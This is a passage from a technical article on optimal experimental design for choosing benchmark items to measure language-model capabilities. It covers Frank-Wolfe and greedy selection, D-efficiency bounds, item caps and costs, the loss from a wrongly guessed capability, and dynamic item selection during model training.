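| 1 | 43% / 21% / 36% | 2.44 (mathematics) | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 36% / 34% / 30% | 2.10 (mixed) | 0.95 | 0.999 |
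| 3 | 35% / 32% / 33% | 2.04 (mathematics) | 0.98 | 0.9997 |

Wynn's algorithm chooses the same item but always takes the step 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of items already in the test. This step is equivalent to adding one whole item, which multiplies each old share by n/(n + 1) and adds 1/(n + 1) to the share of the new item's type. Every allocation therefore has a whole number of items of each type and needs no rounding, as Freise, Gaffke and Schwabe (2019) note in *The adaptive Wynn-algorithm in generalized linear models with univariate response*. If the test starts with one coding and one mathematics item, Wynn's first step is 1/3, the same as the exact step. The algorithm then adds the three types in rotation, and at 100 items the test has 34 of one type and 33 of each of the others.

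The drawback is that Wynn's algorithm can't remove items already in the test. If the test has 50 coding and 50 mathematics items, the exact step would move a third of the budget to mixed items at once, but Wynn's step is only 1/101. Reaching equal shares therefore takes 50 more items, all mixed, which brings the test to 150. According to *Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008), Wynn's steps must generally shrink towards zero while their sum grows without limit. Steps that didn't shrink would keep overshooting the optimum, and steps with a finite sum might not add up to enough to correct a bad start.

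### Greedy selection makes the same choices

An evaluator who has never heard of Frank-Wolfe might build a test greedily, adding at each turn the item that most increases the determinant. For pass/fail items this is Wynn's algorithm. Let J = nM(w) be the total information so far. Adding item i changes the log-determinant by

$$\log\det(J+I_i)-\log\det J = \log(1+x_i), \qquad x_i = \lambda_i\,\mathbf{a}_i^{\top}J^{-1}\mathbf{a}_i = \frac{g_i(w)}{n}$$

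Both rules rank the items in the same order, because the logarithm rises with xᵢ and xᵢ is proportional to the sensitivity. If the test contains one coding item and one mathematics item, adding another item of either type would double the determinant, and adding one that mixes the two would triple it.

The agreement depends on both the determinant criterion and rank-one items. Under A-optimality, which minimises the summed variances, the gradient for item i is λᵢaᵢᵀJ⁻²aᵢ, but adding the item reduces the sum by the gradient divided by 1 + xᵢ, which can reverse the order of two items. Suppose the test so far provides information of 1 about coding and 0.5 about mathematics, and the candidates are a coding item with information 1 and a mathematics item with information 0.2. The gradients are 1 and 0.8, which favours the coding item. But the mathematics item would reduce the sum more, because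 it would lower the mathematics variance from 2 to 1.43, while the coding item would lower the coding variance from 1 to 0.5.

When items have several scored parts, the gradient and the true gain can rank them differently, even for the determinant. The gradient is then trace(J⁻¹Iᵢ), the sum of the eigenvalues of J⁻¹Iᵢ, whereas the true gain is the sum of log(1 + x) over those eigenvalues. A single question with an eigenvalue of 2 has a larger gradient than a two-part question with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.9 (2 against 1.8) but a smaller true gain (1.10 against 1.28), because the logarithm grows more slowly as x increases, so information concentrated in one direction adds less. *Optimal Design for Multinomial Logit Model with Applications to Best Assortment Identification* (2026) runs Frank-Wolfe with the trace as gradient for experiments where each response is a choice among several options.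 An evaluator who records which wrong answer a model picked, not just whether it passed, would need that version.

All these differences matter mainly for the first few items, because as the test grows, each new item becomes small relative to J and log(1 + x) is then nearly equal to x.

### How quickly the shares converge

The standard proof that Frank-Wolfe converges assumes a smooth objective, meaning that some constant limits how fast the gradient changes as the shares change. The log-determinant has no such constant. If mathematics items have a share of t and coding items have the rest, the sensitivity of a mathematics item is 1/t. This is 10 at a share of 10% and 100 at 1%, and it grows without limit as the design approaches one that can't measure mathematics at all. The standard guarantee therefore doesn't apply to D-optimal design, although the algorithm works well on it.

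Khachiyan closed this gap with an argument specific to this problem. Zhao and Freund identified the two general properties behind it. The first is that multiplying M by a constant t changes log det M by d log t, whatever M is. The second is self-concordance, which limits how fast the curvature can change when distance is measured by the objective's local curvature. As a result, the objective can be very steep only near a singular design, and the algorithm soon moves away from such designs.

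Their proof has two phases. While the largest sensitivity is above 2d, each move reduces the shortfall in log det M by at least a fixed fraction. Once it is at or below 2d, each move increases the reciprocal of the shortfall by at least 1/(12d²). If δ₀ is the shortfall at the start, the number of moves needed to bring it below ε is at most about

$$5.3\,(\delta_0+d)\,\ln(10.6\,\delta_0) + 12d^2\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}-\frac{1}{\delta_0}\right)$$

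If all N items start with equal shares, δ₀ is at most d ln(N/d). For 500 items, three capabilities and a target efficiency of 99%, the bound is about 4,100 moves. Each move takes about a dozen multiplications per item, so even this worst case is trivial to compute. Changing the scale of the capabilities changes neither the bound nor the D-optimal design.

Relative smoothness, another substitute for the textbook assumption, is of limited help here. It compares the curvature of the objective with that of a reference function. *A Fully Adaptive Frank-Wolfe Algorithm for Relatively Smooth Problems* (Vyguzov and Stonyakin, 2025) lists D-optimal design among the problems with this property, but its convergence theorem also requires a finite bound on the distance that the reference function defines. The usual reference function for D-optimal design, the negative sum of the logarithms of the budget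 shares, is infinite whenever an item has no budget, and Frank-Wolfe always moves towards an allocation that gives the whole budget to one item.

The plain algorithm is slow to reach high accuracy because it can lower a bad item's share only by adding weight to other items. Suppose the mixed items have difficulty 3, which makes them too hard to receive any budget at the optimum, and the starting shares are 45%, 45% and 10%, with the mixed items at 10%. Three moves of the plain algorithm leave 7.5% on the mixed items and raise the efficiency only from 0.94 to 0.95. An away step instead takes weight from the item with the smallest sensitivity and spreads it over the rest in proportion to their shares. In this example, one away step removes the mixed items and reaches the optimum.

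Atwood introduced away steps into D-optimal design in 1973. Experiments suggested that they shrink the gap by a roughly constant factor per move, and Zhao (2023) first proved that this holds from any starting point, in *New Analysis of An Away-Step Frank-Wolfe Method for Minimizing Logarithmically-Homogeneous Barriers*. The factor depends on the geometry of the item bank and can be close to 1. In Zhao's experiments, the method also ended with weight on fewer items than competing methods did.

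Yu's cocktail algorithm combines a Fedorov step, exchanges of weight between similar items, and an older multiplicative rule that replaces each share wᵢ by wᵢgᵢ/d. Used alone, the multiplicative rule is slow to shift weight between near-duplicates, because their sensitivities are almost equal and the ratio between their shares barely changes each round. The exchanges fix this, sometimes making the computation faster by orders of magnitude. Yu left the plain Fedorov algorithm out of the comparison because it was so slow, though that comparison used the one-in-a-million tolerance as its stopping rule. Near-duplicate items are common in benchmarks, but moving weight between them hardly changes the determinant because they are so similar.

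Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Averaging in John Ellipsoid Approximation* that some modern methods are slow because they run the multiplicative rule and return the average of all the allocations they visited. On an explicit example with four items and two capabilities, the gap of the average shrinks only in proportion to 1/T after T rounds, while the gap of the last allocation shrinks by a constant factor per round. An evaluator who uses the rule can avoid this slowness by returning the last allocation instead. For a bank of a few thousand items and a handful of capabilities, any of these algorithms is fast enough.

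### What the greedy bound guarantees

Convergence concerns fractional shares, with as many repetitions of each item as the optimum calls for. A separate guarantee covers greedy selection of n whole items, each used at most once. It needs a starting matrix J₀ with an inverse, since the log-determinant of an empty test is otherwise minus infinity. A prior distribution supplies one. If the evaluator's prior gives each capability a variance of 1, J₀ is the identity matrix. The value of a set S of items is then its gain over the prior:

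$$f(S) = \log\det\Big(J_0+\sum_{i\in S} I_i\Big) - \log\det J_0$$

This function is submodular, meaning that an item adds less the more items the test already has. Let S\* be the best set of n items. Adding all of S\* to the current set S would raise its value to at least f(S\*), and because of diminishing returns, this gain is at most the sum of what the n items would each add to S alone. At least one item must therefore close at least 1/n of the shortfall, f(S\*) − f(S), and the greedy choice gains at least as much as that item. After n picks, the shortfall is at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of its starting value, which is less than 1/e, or about 37%. Greedy selection therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible f. *IRDS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses greedy log-determinant selection to choose training problems for language models, credits this result to a 1978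 paper by Nemhauser and colleagues.

It would be a mistake to read the figure as a D-efficiency of 63%. The bound applies to a logarithm, and converting it gives

$$\text{D-efficiency} \ge \exp\left(-\frac{f(S^*)}{e\,d}\right)$$

The guaranteed efficiency falls as the test gets longer, because f(S\*) grows. With the same three item types, plenty of items of each type and a prior variance of 1 for each capability, the prior carries as much information as four coding and four mathematics items. The best test of 100 therefore has 32 coding, 32 mathematics and 36 mixed items, and multiplies the determinant by 243. The bound guarantees a factor of only 243^0.63, about 32, which corresponds to an efficiency of 0.36. For 1,000 items, the guaranteed efficiency drops to 0.16. Greedy selection still finds the best test in both cases. It picks four mixed items to balance the prior and then rotates through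 the types.

The guaranteed efficiency also depends on the prior. Raising the prior variances from 1 to 100 barely changes the 100-item problem, but it makes f(S\*) much larger because the starting determinant is so small, and the guaranteed efficiency falls to 0.07. The bound proves that greedy selection can't fail completely on any bank, however irregular, but it greatly overestimates how much greedy selection loses in practice.

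### Items that can run only once

In the fractional theory, the tenth run of an item counts as much as the first. That works for the three types in the example, because each type can contain many different questions, but it doesn't work for ten runs of one question. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, runs after the first add no information. Even when the answers vary, anything peculiar to that model on that question, such as having seen a similar one in training, affects every run.

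A small extension of the response model shows how much is lost. Add to the logit a deviation that belongs to this model and this item, with variance s² across items. To a first approximation, r runs of one item then provide the information

$$\frac{r\lambda}{1+r\lambda s^2}\,\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^{\top}$$

which never exceeds aaᵀ/s², however large r is. With λ = 0.25 and s = 1, the factor in front of aaᵀ is 0.2 for one run and 0.71 for ten runs. Ten fresh items with the same loadings would give 2.0. Ten runs are therefore worth between three and four fresh items, and an unlimited number of runs is worth five. Reruns do measure the pass rate on that particular question more precisely, but an evaluator who wants θ should usually buy a new question instead.

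The remedy is to cap each item's share at 1/n, so a test of n items uses each one at most once. Only the third step of the algorithm changes. The linear approximation is now largest when the n items with the highest sensitivities get 1/n each, so the algorithm moves the allocation towards that set instead of towards one item. The formula for α no longer applies because the direction involves many items, but a one-dimensional search finds the best step.

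The certificate changes in the same way. No capped allocation v can make the sum of vᵢgᵢ(w) larger than the average sensitivity of the top n items. The argument behind the original certificate then gives

$$\text{D-efficiency relative to the best capped design} \ge \frac{d}{\text{average of the } n \text{ largest } g_i(w)}$$

Suppose the evaluator wants 100 items and the bank has only 20 mixed items but plenty of coding and mathematics items. The algorithm starts with 50 coding and 50 mathematics items. The 100 items with the highest sensitivity are then the 20 mixed items, at 4 each, and 80 others, at 2 each. Their average is 2.4, so the starting design has an efficiency of at least 0.83. If the algorithm splits the 80 evenly between coding and mathematics, a full step with α = 1 gives 40 coding, 40 mathematics and 20 mixed items. Mixed items now have a sensitivity of 2.5 and the others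 1.875, so the average over the 100 is exactly 2 and the design is optimal under the cap. The original certificate would guarantee an efficiency of only 0.80, because it compares the design with one that uses more mixed items than the bank has.

Böhning's vertex exchange method instead moves weight between two items at a time, from the least sensitive item with positive weight to the most sensitive item. *PNOD* (2024) describes an extension to capped shares, in which the receiving item must still be below its cap. The best amount to move again has a closed form, and the evaluator reduces this amount if it would push either share past its limit.

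### Unequal costs

If item i costs cᵢ and the total budget is C, the evaluator can allocate money instead of items. Let uᵢ be the share of the money that goes to item i. That share buys uᵢC/cᵢ runs, so the total information is

$$C\sum_i u_i\,\frac{I_i}{c_i}$$

This is the original problem with each item's information divided by its cost, and the algorithm needs no other change. In the running example, mixed items should get no budget once their weight λ₃ falls to 1/8, half that of the others. Doubling their price has the same effect as halving their information, so an evaluator who pays twice as much for a mixed item as for a coding or mathematics item should buy no mixed items.

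When each item can run only once, the share of money for item i can't exceed cᵢ/C. The third step then ranks the items by gᵢ/cᵢ and funds them in that order until the budget runs out, with a fraction of the last item if necessary. Zhao and Freund give the example of choosing which machine-learning pipelines to run within a time limit, each at most once. Their convergence bound holds for any convex set of permitted allocations, so caps and costs affect it only through the starting shortfall δ₀. Zhao also allows several limits at once, such as money and labour. An evaluation that needs human graders might have both limits, which would make the third step a small linear programming problem.

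Costs complicate greedy selection more. The natural rule is to add the item with the highest gain per unit of cost, log(1 + xᵢ)/cᵢ, but this can disagree with Frank-Wolfe even for pass/fail items. For example, one item might have x = 2 and a cost of 2, and another x = 0.8 and a cost of 1. Frank-Wolfe selects the first because its gradient per unit of cost is higher (1 compared with 0.8), while the greedy rule selects the second because its true gain per unit of cost is higher (0.59 compared with 0.55).

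The 63% guarantee also fails for this rule, as we can see from an example that borrows the 60-fold cost difference between Krumdick and colleagues' two tasks. Suppose the budget is $60 and there are only two items, one that costs $1 and gains 0.02 and another that costs $60 and gains 1. The rule buys the cheaper item first because it has the better ratio of gain to cost, and then can't afford the other with the remaining $59. The test ends with 2% of the available gain. Comparing the finished test with the best single item that the budget allows, and keeping the better one, prevents such large losses. They are unlikely anyway when every item costs only a small part of the budget.

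### From shares to whole items

When each type contains many items, rounding the shares does little harm. Splitting 50 items equally among three types would give 16.67 of each, and a test with 17, 17 and 16 has an efficiency of 0.9998. A test of four items has to use one type twice, which lowers the efficiency to 0.97.

With capped shares, most items need no rounding. At the optimum, items above some threshold of sensitivity are at their cap, items below it get no budget, and only items exactly at the threshold can have a share in between. Keeping M(w) fixed imposes d(d + 1)/2 linear equations on the shares, and requiring them to sum to 1 adds another. Some optimal allocation therefore has at most 1 + d(d + 1)/2 fractional items, regardless of the size of the test. Frank-Wolfe may not find that allocation, because it averages over many sets of top items and can leave small fractions on items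 across the bank.

A practical procedure is to take the n items with the largest shares and then try swaps. If u = √λᵢ aᵢ for an item in the test and v = √λⱼ aⱼ for one outside it, swapping them multiplies the determinant by

$$(1-\mathbf{u}^{\top}J^{-1}\mathbf{u})(1+\mathbf{v}^{\top}J^{-1}\mathbf{v})+(\mathbf{u}^{\top}J^{-1}\mathbf{v})^2$$

The evaluator makes any swap for which this factor is above 1 and stops when none is left. The resulting test may not be the best possible, because an improvement might require swapping several items at once. But no whole-item test can have a larger determinant than the best capped fractional design, so comparing the two shows the most that further searching could gain. If the rounded test reaches 99% of the fractional optimum, further searching can save at most one item in a hundred.

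To find the best whole-item test with certainty, Hendrych, Besançon and Pokutta (2023), in *Solving Optimal Experiment Design with Mixed-Integer Convex Methods*, search using branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases by restricting how often an item may appear. In each case, Frank-Wolfe solves a fractional problem, and the gap gives an upper limit on the determinant that any test in that case could reach. If the limit is below the determinant of a test already found, the search drops the case. The limit is valid at every stage of Frank-Wolfe, so the search doesn't have to solve each fractional problem to high accuracy.

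The number of cases can still grow exponentially with the number of items. *Boscia.jl* (Xiao, Hendrych and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the software behind this method, reports that the search often finds the best solution early and spends most of its time proving that nothing better exists. An evaluator who needs a good test, but doesn't need proof that it is the best one, can stop the search long before it finishes.

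## Why a design built on a guessed capability fails

Frank-Wolfe and greedy selection both need every item's weight, which depends on the model's capabilities, θ. An evaluator would therefore need to know θ to choose the best items for measuring it, but knowing θ would make the test unnecessary.

Cochran (1972), in *Experiments for Non-Linear Functions*, traces this circularity to a problem that Ronald Fisher solved in 1922, estimating the density θ of small organisms in a liquid. The laboratory draws samples of volume x and can detect only whether a sample contains any organisms. The information that n samples give about log θ is n(θx)²/(e^{θx} − 1), which peaks at θx = 1.59, so the best volume is 1.59/θ. Cochran points out that an experimenter who could supply θ would not need the statistician's help. In practice, experimenters often knew the density only to within a factor of 100 or 1,000.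 If the true density is a tenth of the guess, the samples give 23% of the attainable information. If it is ten times the guess, nearly every sample contains organisms, and the samples give about 0.005%.

The usual approach is to guess a value of θ and use the design that would be optimal if the guess were correct. Chernoff (1953) named this a locally optimal design in *Locally Optimal Designs for Estimating Parameters*. Chernoff used Fisher's information matrix as the criterion and proved a limit, similar to the one given earlier, on how many distinct experiments such a design needs. In *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models*, Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues (2006) still considered this "design dependence problem" largely unresolved. The remedies they survey include averaging over a range of parameter values and updating the estimate in stages.

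### A wrong guess about one capability

Suppose a bank has items of every difficulty, and the evaluator picks items located exactly at the guessed capability. If the guess is off by Δ, the logit on these items is aΔ instead of zero. The share of the attainable information that they keep is

$$\frac{\lambda(a\Delta)}{\lambda(0)} = \frac{1}{\cosh^2(a\Delta/2)}$$

where λ(z) is the weight p(1 − p) at logit z. The table gives the information per item for two discriminations, with the share of the attainable information in brackets.

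| Error in the guess | Discrimination 1 | Discrimination 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 (100%) | 1.000 (100%) |
| 1 logit | 0.197 (79%) | 0.420 (42%) |
| 2 logits | 0.105 (42%) | 0.071 (7%) |
| 3 logits | 0.045 (18%) | 0.010 (1%) |

If the evaluator guesses a capability 3 logits too low and the items have discrimination 1, they would need about 550 items to match 100 well-chosen ones. With discrimination 2, they would need about 10,000.

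The sharper item is four times as informative when the guess is right, but it is less informative once the guess is off by more than about 1.66 logits, where cosh(Δ) = 2cosh(Δ/2) and the two items give equal information. More generally, the most informative discrimination for an error of Δ is about 2.4/Δ, which is 2.4 for an error of one logit and 0.8 for three. The usual rule of matching difficulty to ability and taking the highest discrimination available therefore selects the items that lose the most information when the guess is poor. Bürkner and colleagues consider locally optimal tests of limited practical use because someone has to guess the ability first.

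*Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (Atkinson and Woods, 2015) suggests, as a rule of thumb, keeping pass probabilities between 0.15 and 0.85. Within that range, an item keeps at least half of its peak information. If an item is matched to the guessed capability, the guess can be off by 1.7 logits at discrimination 1, but only 0.87 at discrimination 2, before the pass probability leaves the range.

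The same curve causes trouble in calibration, where the evaluator chooses models of known capability to estimate an item's difficulty and discrimination. Atkinson and Woods work out the equivalent regression problem. The D-optimal design allocates half the runs to models with a pass probability of 0.18 and half to models with a pass probability of 0.82. For an item of difficulty 0, these models have capabilities of ±3.1 if the discrimination is 0.5 and ±0.77 if it is 2. An evaluator who assumes 0.5 when the true value is 2 gets a D-efficiency of 5.7%, because the chosen models almost always pass or almost always fail. The opposite mistake gives 41.5%. As in Fisher's problem, efficiency falls much further when the error leads to near-certain outcomes.

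### A wrong guess about two capabilities

With several capabilities, a wrong guess can also make the evaluator combine items in the wrong proportions. For the coding, mathematics and mixed items used before, all of difficulty 0, the optimal allocation at θ = (0, 0) was one third each. At (2, 2) it is half coding and half mathematics, with no mixed items. At (2, −2) it is 28% coding, 28% mathematics and 44% mixed. Each row of the table below gives the D-efficiency of the allocation that is optimal at one of these guesses, for each possible true θ.

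| Guess used for the design | Truth (0, 0) | Truth (2, 2) | Truth (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 100% | 77% | 98% |
| (2, 2) | 87% | 100% | 61% |
| (2, −2) | 99% | 69% | 100% |

The loss from guessing (0, 0) is 23% at (2, 2) but only 2% at (2, −2), although both points are equally far from the guess. The direction of the error matters because a mixed item's logit is the sum of the two capabilities. At (2, 2), the model passes 98% of mixed items, compared with 88% of the others, so the third of the budget that goes to mixed items is mostly wasted. At (2, −2), the capabilities cancel out, and the model has a 50% chance of passing a mixed item.

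For a 100-item test of a model at (2, 2), the equal allocation gives a standard error of 0.50 logits for each capability, while the optimal allocation gives 0.44. Most of the loss of precision at (2, 2) occurs because all three item types are too easy for such a model, not because of the guess. Even the best allocation there gives only 36% as much precision per item as the best allocation at (0, 0). D-efficiency leaves this loss out because it compares designs from the same bank.

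The ellipsoid from the equivalence theorem explains why whole types of item enter or leave the optimal design. At (0, 0), the vectors √λᵢ aᵢ for coding and mathematics items lie 0.5 from the origin, and the vector for mixed items lies 0.71 away. A circle centred on the origin that passes through the first two vectors leaves the third outside, so the optimal design must include mixed items. At (2, 2), the coding and mathematics vectors lie 0.32 from the origin and the mixed vector only 0.19, which is inside the circle. As both capabilities rise equally from zero, the mixed items' share shrinks from one third and reaches zero at about 1.06 logits. An evaluator whose guess is above that point selects no mixed items, however informative they may be for the real model.

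Small changes in the assumed parameters can also change the optimal design in other experiments. In an example by Atkinson and Woods with two adjustable factors, raising the intercept of the logit from 2 to 2.5 reduces the number of distinct settings in the optimal design from four to three.

The loss from a wrong guess can grow with the number of unknowns. *D-Optimal Design for the Rasch Counts Model with Multiple Binary Predictors* (Graßhoff, Holling and Schwabe, 2018) covers tests that are scored by the number of correct answers and used to estimate how much each of several features adds to an item's difficulty. If the features make items much harder, the optimal design uses only items with at most one feature. If the features have no effect, that design's efficiency is 84% with two features, 59% with three and 31% with six. A design that uses every combination of features equally can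 also perform poorly, with efficiency as low as 11% for six features when the effects are strong.

### A limit on the damage

A poor guess can't do unlimited harm if it gets every item's logit approximately right. Let θ₀ be the guess and θ the truth, and suppose that no item's logit is wrong by more than δ, so that |aᵢ·(θ − θ₀)| ≤ δ for every item in the bank. Then the design that is optimal at the guess satisfies

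$$\text{D-efficiency at } \boldsymbol{\theta} \ge e^{-2\delta}$$

The proof starts with a single weight. The derivative of log λ(z) with respect to the logit z is 1 − 2p, which always lies between −1 and 1. Changing the logit by at most δ therefore changes the logarithm of the weight by at most δ:

$$e^{-\delta}\lambda_i(\boldsymbol{\theta}_0) \le \lambda_i(\boldsymbol{\theta}) \le e^{\delta}\lambda_i(\boldsymbol{\theta}_0)$$

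For any allocation w and any vector v, vᵀM(w; θ)v is the sum of wᵢλᵢ(θ)(aᵢ·v)², so it also changes by a factor between e^{−δ} and e^{δ}. The same bounds apply to each eigenvalue of the information matrix. The determinant is the product of the d eigenvalues, so it changes by a factor between e^{−dδ} and e^{dδ}.

Now let w₀ be the optimal allocation at the guess and w\* the optimal allocation at the truth. Then

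$$\begin{aligned}
\det M(w_0;\boldsymbol{\theta}) &\ge e^{-d\delta}\det M(w_0;\boldsymbol{\theta}_0)\\
&\ge e^{-d\delta}\det M(w^*;\boldsymbol{\theta}_0)\\
&\ge e^{-2d\delta}\det M(w^*;\boldsymbol{\theta})
\end{aligned}$$

The middle step holds because w₀ is the best allocation at θ₀. Dividing by det M(w\*; θ) and taking the d-th root gives the bound.

The argument holds whatever allocations are allowed, so it also covers whole-item tests, capped shares and unequal costs. It extends to designs that are not optimal at the guess. If greedy selection produces a design with an efficiency of 0.95 at the guess, that design's efficiency at the truth is at least 0.95e^{−2δ}.

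For the three item types, the bound is very loose. Moving from (0, 0) to (2, 2) changes the mixed items' logit by 4, so the guaranteed efficiency is e^{−8}, or 0.0003, while the actual figure is 0.77. For (2, −2) the largest change is 2, and the guarantee is 0.018 against an actual 0.98. Much of the slack comes from allowing some weights to rise by the largest possible factor while others fall by it. A factor common to all the weights has no effect on which allocation is best. Repeating the proof with the actual changes gives

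$$\text{D-efficiency at } \boldsymbol{\theta} \ge \frac{\min_i \lambda_i(\boldsymbol{\theta})/\lambda_i(\boldsymbol{\theta}_0)}{\max_i \lambda_i(\boldsymbol{\theta})/\lambda_i(\boldsymbol{\theta}_0)}$$

At (2, 2), coding and mathematics items keep 42% of their weight and mixed items keep 7%, so this version guarantees an efficiency of 0.17. At (2, −2) it guarantees 0.42. Both figures are still well below the actual efficiencies, because the bound doesn't account for the design spreading its budget over several item types.

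For some banks, however, the original bound is almost exact. Suppose a bank for one capability has only items of difficulty −5 and 5, all with discrimination 1. An evaluator whose guess is just below 0 chooses the easy items. If the true capability is 1, the easy items have a weight of 0.0025 and the hard ones 0.0177, so the efficiency is 0.14, just above the guaranteed e^{−2} = 0.135. Therefore, no better bound that depends only on δ can hold for every bank.

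When the item bank is well stocked and the errors are small, the loss is much smaller than the bound implies, because it grows with the square of the error. A matched item whose logit is wrong by 0.5 gives 94% of the attainable information, while the bound guarantees only 37%. The bound guarantees 90% only if every logit is right to within about 0.05.

A locally optimal design can also look reassuring when its performance is averaged over many possible parameter values. In *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty*, Idais (2026) studied a logistic curve with a guessed intercept and slope of 3 each, and compared the locally optimal design with the best single design for a distribution of possible values centred on the guess. The locally optimal design was more than 99.99% efficient when both parameters had a variance of 1/3, and 93% to 94% efficient when the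 variance was about 8.

These figures are more favourable than an evaluator should expect, for two reasons. First, the distributions are centred on the guess, so the guess is right on average. Second, the figures are relative to a single compromise design, which is itself inefficient at many of the possible capability values. The percentages in the tables above instead compare each design with the best one for the true capability.

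### Failures that the determinant misses

The information matrix describes the error of an estimate only if the estimate exists. With the guess that was 3 logits too low and 100 items of discrimination 2, the model's pass probability on each item is 0.9975. It therefore has a 78% chance of passing all 100, and a perfect score has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

A prior distribution makes the estimate finite but can't restore the missing information. With a normal prior centred on the guess with a variance of 1, the most probable capability after 100 passes is 2.24 logits above the guess. A model whose true capability is 6 logits above the guess would almost certainly get the same estimate as this one, so the test can't show which is better.

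With several capabilities, there may be no finite estimate even when the model fails many items. If it passes every coding item and half of the mathematics items, the mathematics estimate is finite but the coding estimate isn't. In general, no finite estimate exists if moving θ in some direction v never lowers the logit of a passed item, never raises the logit of a failed item, and changes at least one of these logits. Statisticians call this separation. Atkinson and Woods link it to the same extreme settings at which the weights approach zero.

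A design can also include too few distinct types of item to test the response model. Atkinson and Woods note that an optimal design often needs only as many distinct settings as there are parameters, which leaves no way to check the model. Suppose an evaluator of one capability runs 100 items, all with a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty, and the tested model passes 73 of them. The logistic formula puts its capability 1.0 logit above the difficulty. A formula that also lets the tested model guess the right answer a quarter of the time puts it 0.58 logits above. Both formulas fit the single pass rate perfectly, so the evaluator can't tell from the responses which is right.

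The design for (2, 2) has the same weakness. It contains only coding and mathematics items, and two capability estimates can always fit two pass rates exactly. If the model passes 88% of each, the response model predicts a 98% pass rate on mixed items. That prediction assumes that strength in one capability adds to strength in the other, but the test has no mixed items to check this assumption. Running every question only once doesn't solve the problem if all the selected questions have nearly the same loadings and difficulty.

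Checking a design's assumptions need not require many more subjects. Cochran discusses drug tests that compare two preparations at several doses, where fitting the curves takes at least two doses of each. By his account, David Finney's tables show that using four doses requires no more subjects than using two, and the extra doses let experimenters test for curvature. Cochran also knew of no thorough study of how well the supposedly optimal designs in that field performed when the initial guesses were poor.

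### When the capability keeps moving

A language model in training is an extreme case, because a guess that is right at one checkpoint will be wrong at a later one. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* simulates a training run of 50 checkpoints in which ability rises steadily from −7 to 7. The most informative HellaSwag items are very easy at the start and very hard by the end. An item with discrimination 1 whose difficulty matches the model's ability at the first checkpoint would provide about three millionths of its peak information at the last one.

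The paper's method, Fluid Benchmarking, selects each item by its Fisher information at the current ability estimate. With a single capability, this is greedy D-optimal selection. The authors calibrated a separate two-parameter model for each of six benchmarks on 102 language models, leaving out relatives of the models they planned to test. They then tested six other models at 61 to 94 checkpoints each during training. For one of these, OLMo1-7B, the selected HellaSwag items became harder as the model improved, as in the simulation.

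They compared dynamic selection with fixed subsets from five earlier methods. Anchor Points picks representative items by clustering. tinyBenchmarks and metabench use item response theory, and metabench also filters items by their information. SMART and MAGI supply harder versions of existing benchmarks. The table gives the result for each fixed subset, followed by the result for dynamic selection with the same number of items.

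| Fixed subset (items per benchmark) | Rank distance | Variation during training | Rank correlation with training progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Points (10) | 20.0 / 10.1 | 28.3 / 10.7 | 0.48 / 0.76 |
| Anchor Points (50) | 15.2 / 8.8 | 19.1 / 6.5 | 0.62 / 0.86 |
| tinyBenchmarks (100) | 9.8 / 8.7 | 30.5 / 6.1 | 0.69 / 0.85 |
| metabench (143 on average) | 8.7 / 8.6 | 17.9 / 5.5 | 0.79 / 0.85 |
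| SMART (460) | 15.9 / 14.0 | 10.0 / 2.8 | 0.88 / 0.97 |
| MAGI (1,848) | 14.5 / 8.3 | 20.4 / 4.8 | 0.64 / 0.77 |

Rank distance measures how far a model's rank on one benchmark is from its rank on another benchmark of the same ability, so lower is better. Variation is the total size of the score's changes between checkpoints divided by its net change over the run, so a score that rises smoothly gets a value close to 1. The rank correlation is higher when later checkpoints consistently score better.

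Dynamic selection did better on every measure, but its advantage over metabench in rank distance was tiny. Its main benefit was steadier scores, and a comparison with random items supports this. Scoring 100 random items per benchmark by estimated ability instead of accuracy reduced the rank distance from 16.9 to 10.6, and replacing them with dynamically selected items reduced it further to 8.7. Variation fell only from 19.8 to 17.8 when the scoring changed, and then to 6.1 with dynamic selection. On HellaSwag, ability estimates from random items varied about three times as much as plain accuracy (12.0 against 3.8), while those from dynamically selected items varied less than either (2.0).

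These results don't show exactly how much a wrong guess harms a design, because none of the fixed subsets is a locally optimal design for one assumed ability. Dynamic selection also differs from random selection by favouring items with high discrimination as well as items of suitable difficulty, and a fixed test could favour discriminating items too. To separate the effects, an experiment would need to compare dynamic selection with a fixed test of equally discriminating items chosen for one ability.

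Preferring discriminating items also reduces the number of mislabelled items selected. On average, 100 dynamically selected MMLU items included 0.01 with known labelling errors, compared with 0.75 among 100 random items.

Hofmann and colleagues also found that 50 dynamically selected items per benchmark did better on all three measures than accuracy on the full benchmarks. The variation figures for full accuracy need some caution, because its variation was 23.8, worse than the 10.2 for accuracy on 500 random items, even though sampling adds noise. This is probably because the measure divides by net change, which inflates the figure for any run in which the score barely improves.

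The number of items needed for a given precision also changed during training. Each test of OLMo1-7B on HellaSwag stopped once the standard error was smaller than the average gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway. A fixed-length test would have been too long for some checkpoints or too short for others.

Dynamic selection still depends on calibration. If a new model is better than every model used for calibration, selection soon reaches items that none of those models answered correctly. The calibrated difficulties can't distinguish among these items, so the paper recommends updating the calibration regularly.

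### A nominal fit that worked

A design based on assumed values can nevertheless succeed. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, wanted to estimate the benchmark score that post-trained models can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. They defined this frontier as the 98th percentile of scores and described it with a curve:

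$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(c + kz)$$

where z is the logarithm of compute and y₀, L, c and k are unknown. To save money, they chose which models to evaluate. This reverses the roles of models and items, but the circularity is the same, because the information from each model depends on the unknown curve.

They began with a small anchor set, consisting of models at the lowest and highest compute and up to two near the middle of the curve. A fit to these models supplied the nominal parameter values. The algorithm then added models one at a time, choosing the largest gain per unit of cost in

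$$-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} v_b + \kappa\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log(n_b+\varepsilon)$$

Here B is the number of compute ranges, v_b is the predicted variance of the curve in the middle of range b, and n_b is the number of models chosen from that range. The first term is I-optimality, a form of the V-optimality described earlier. The second is a balance term, where κ sets its strength and ε is a small constant.

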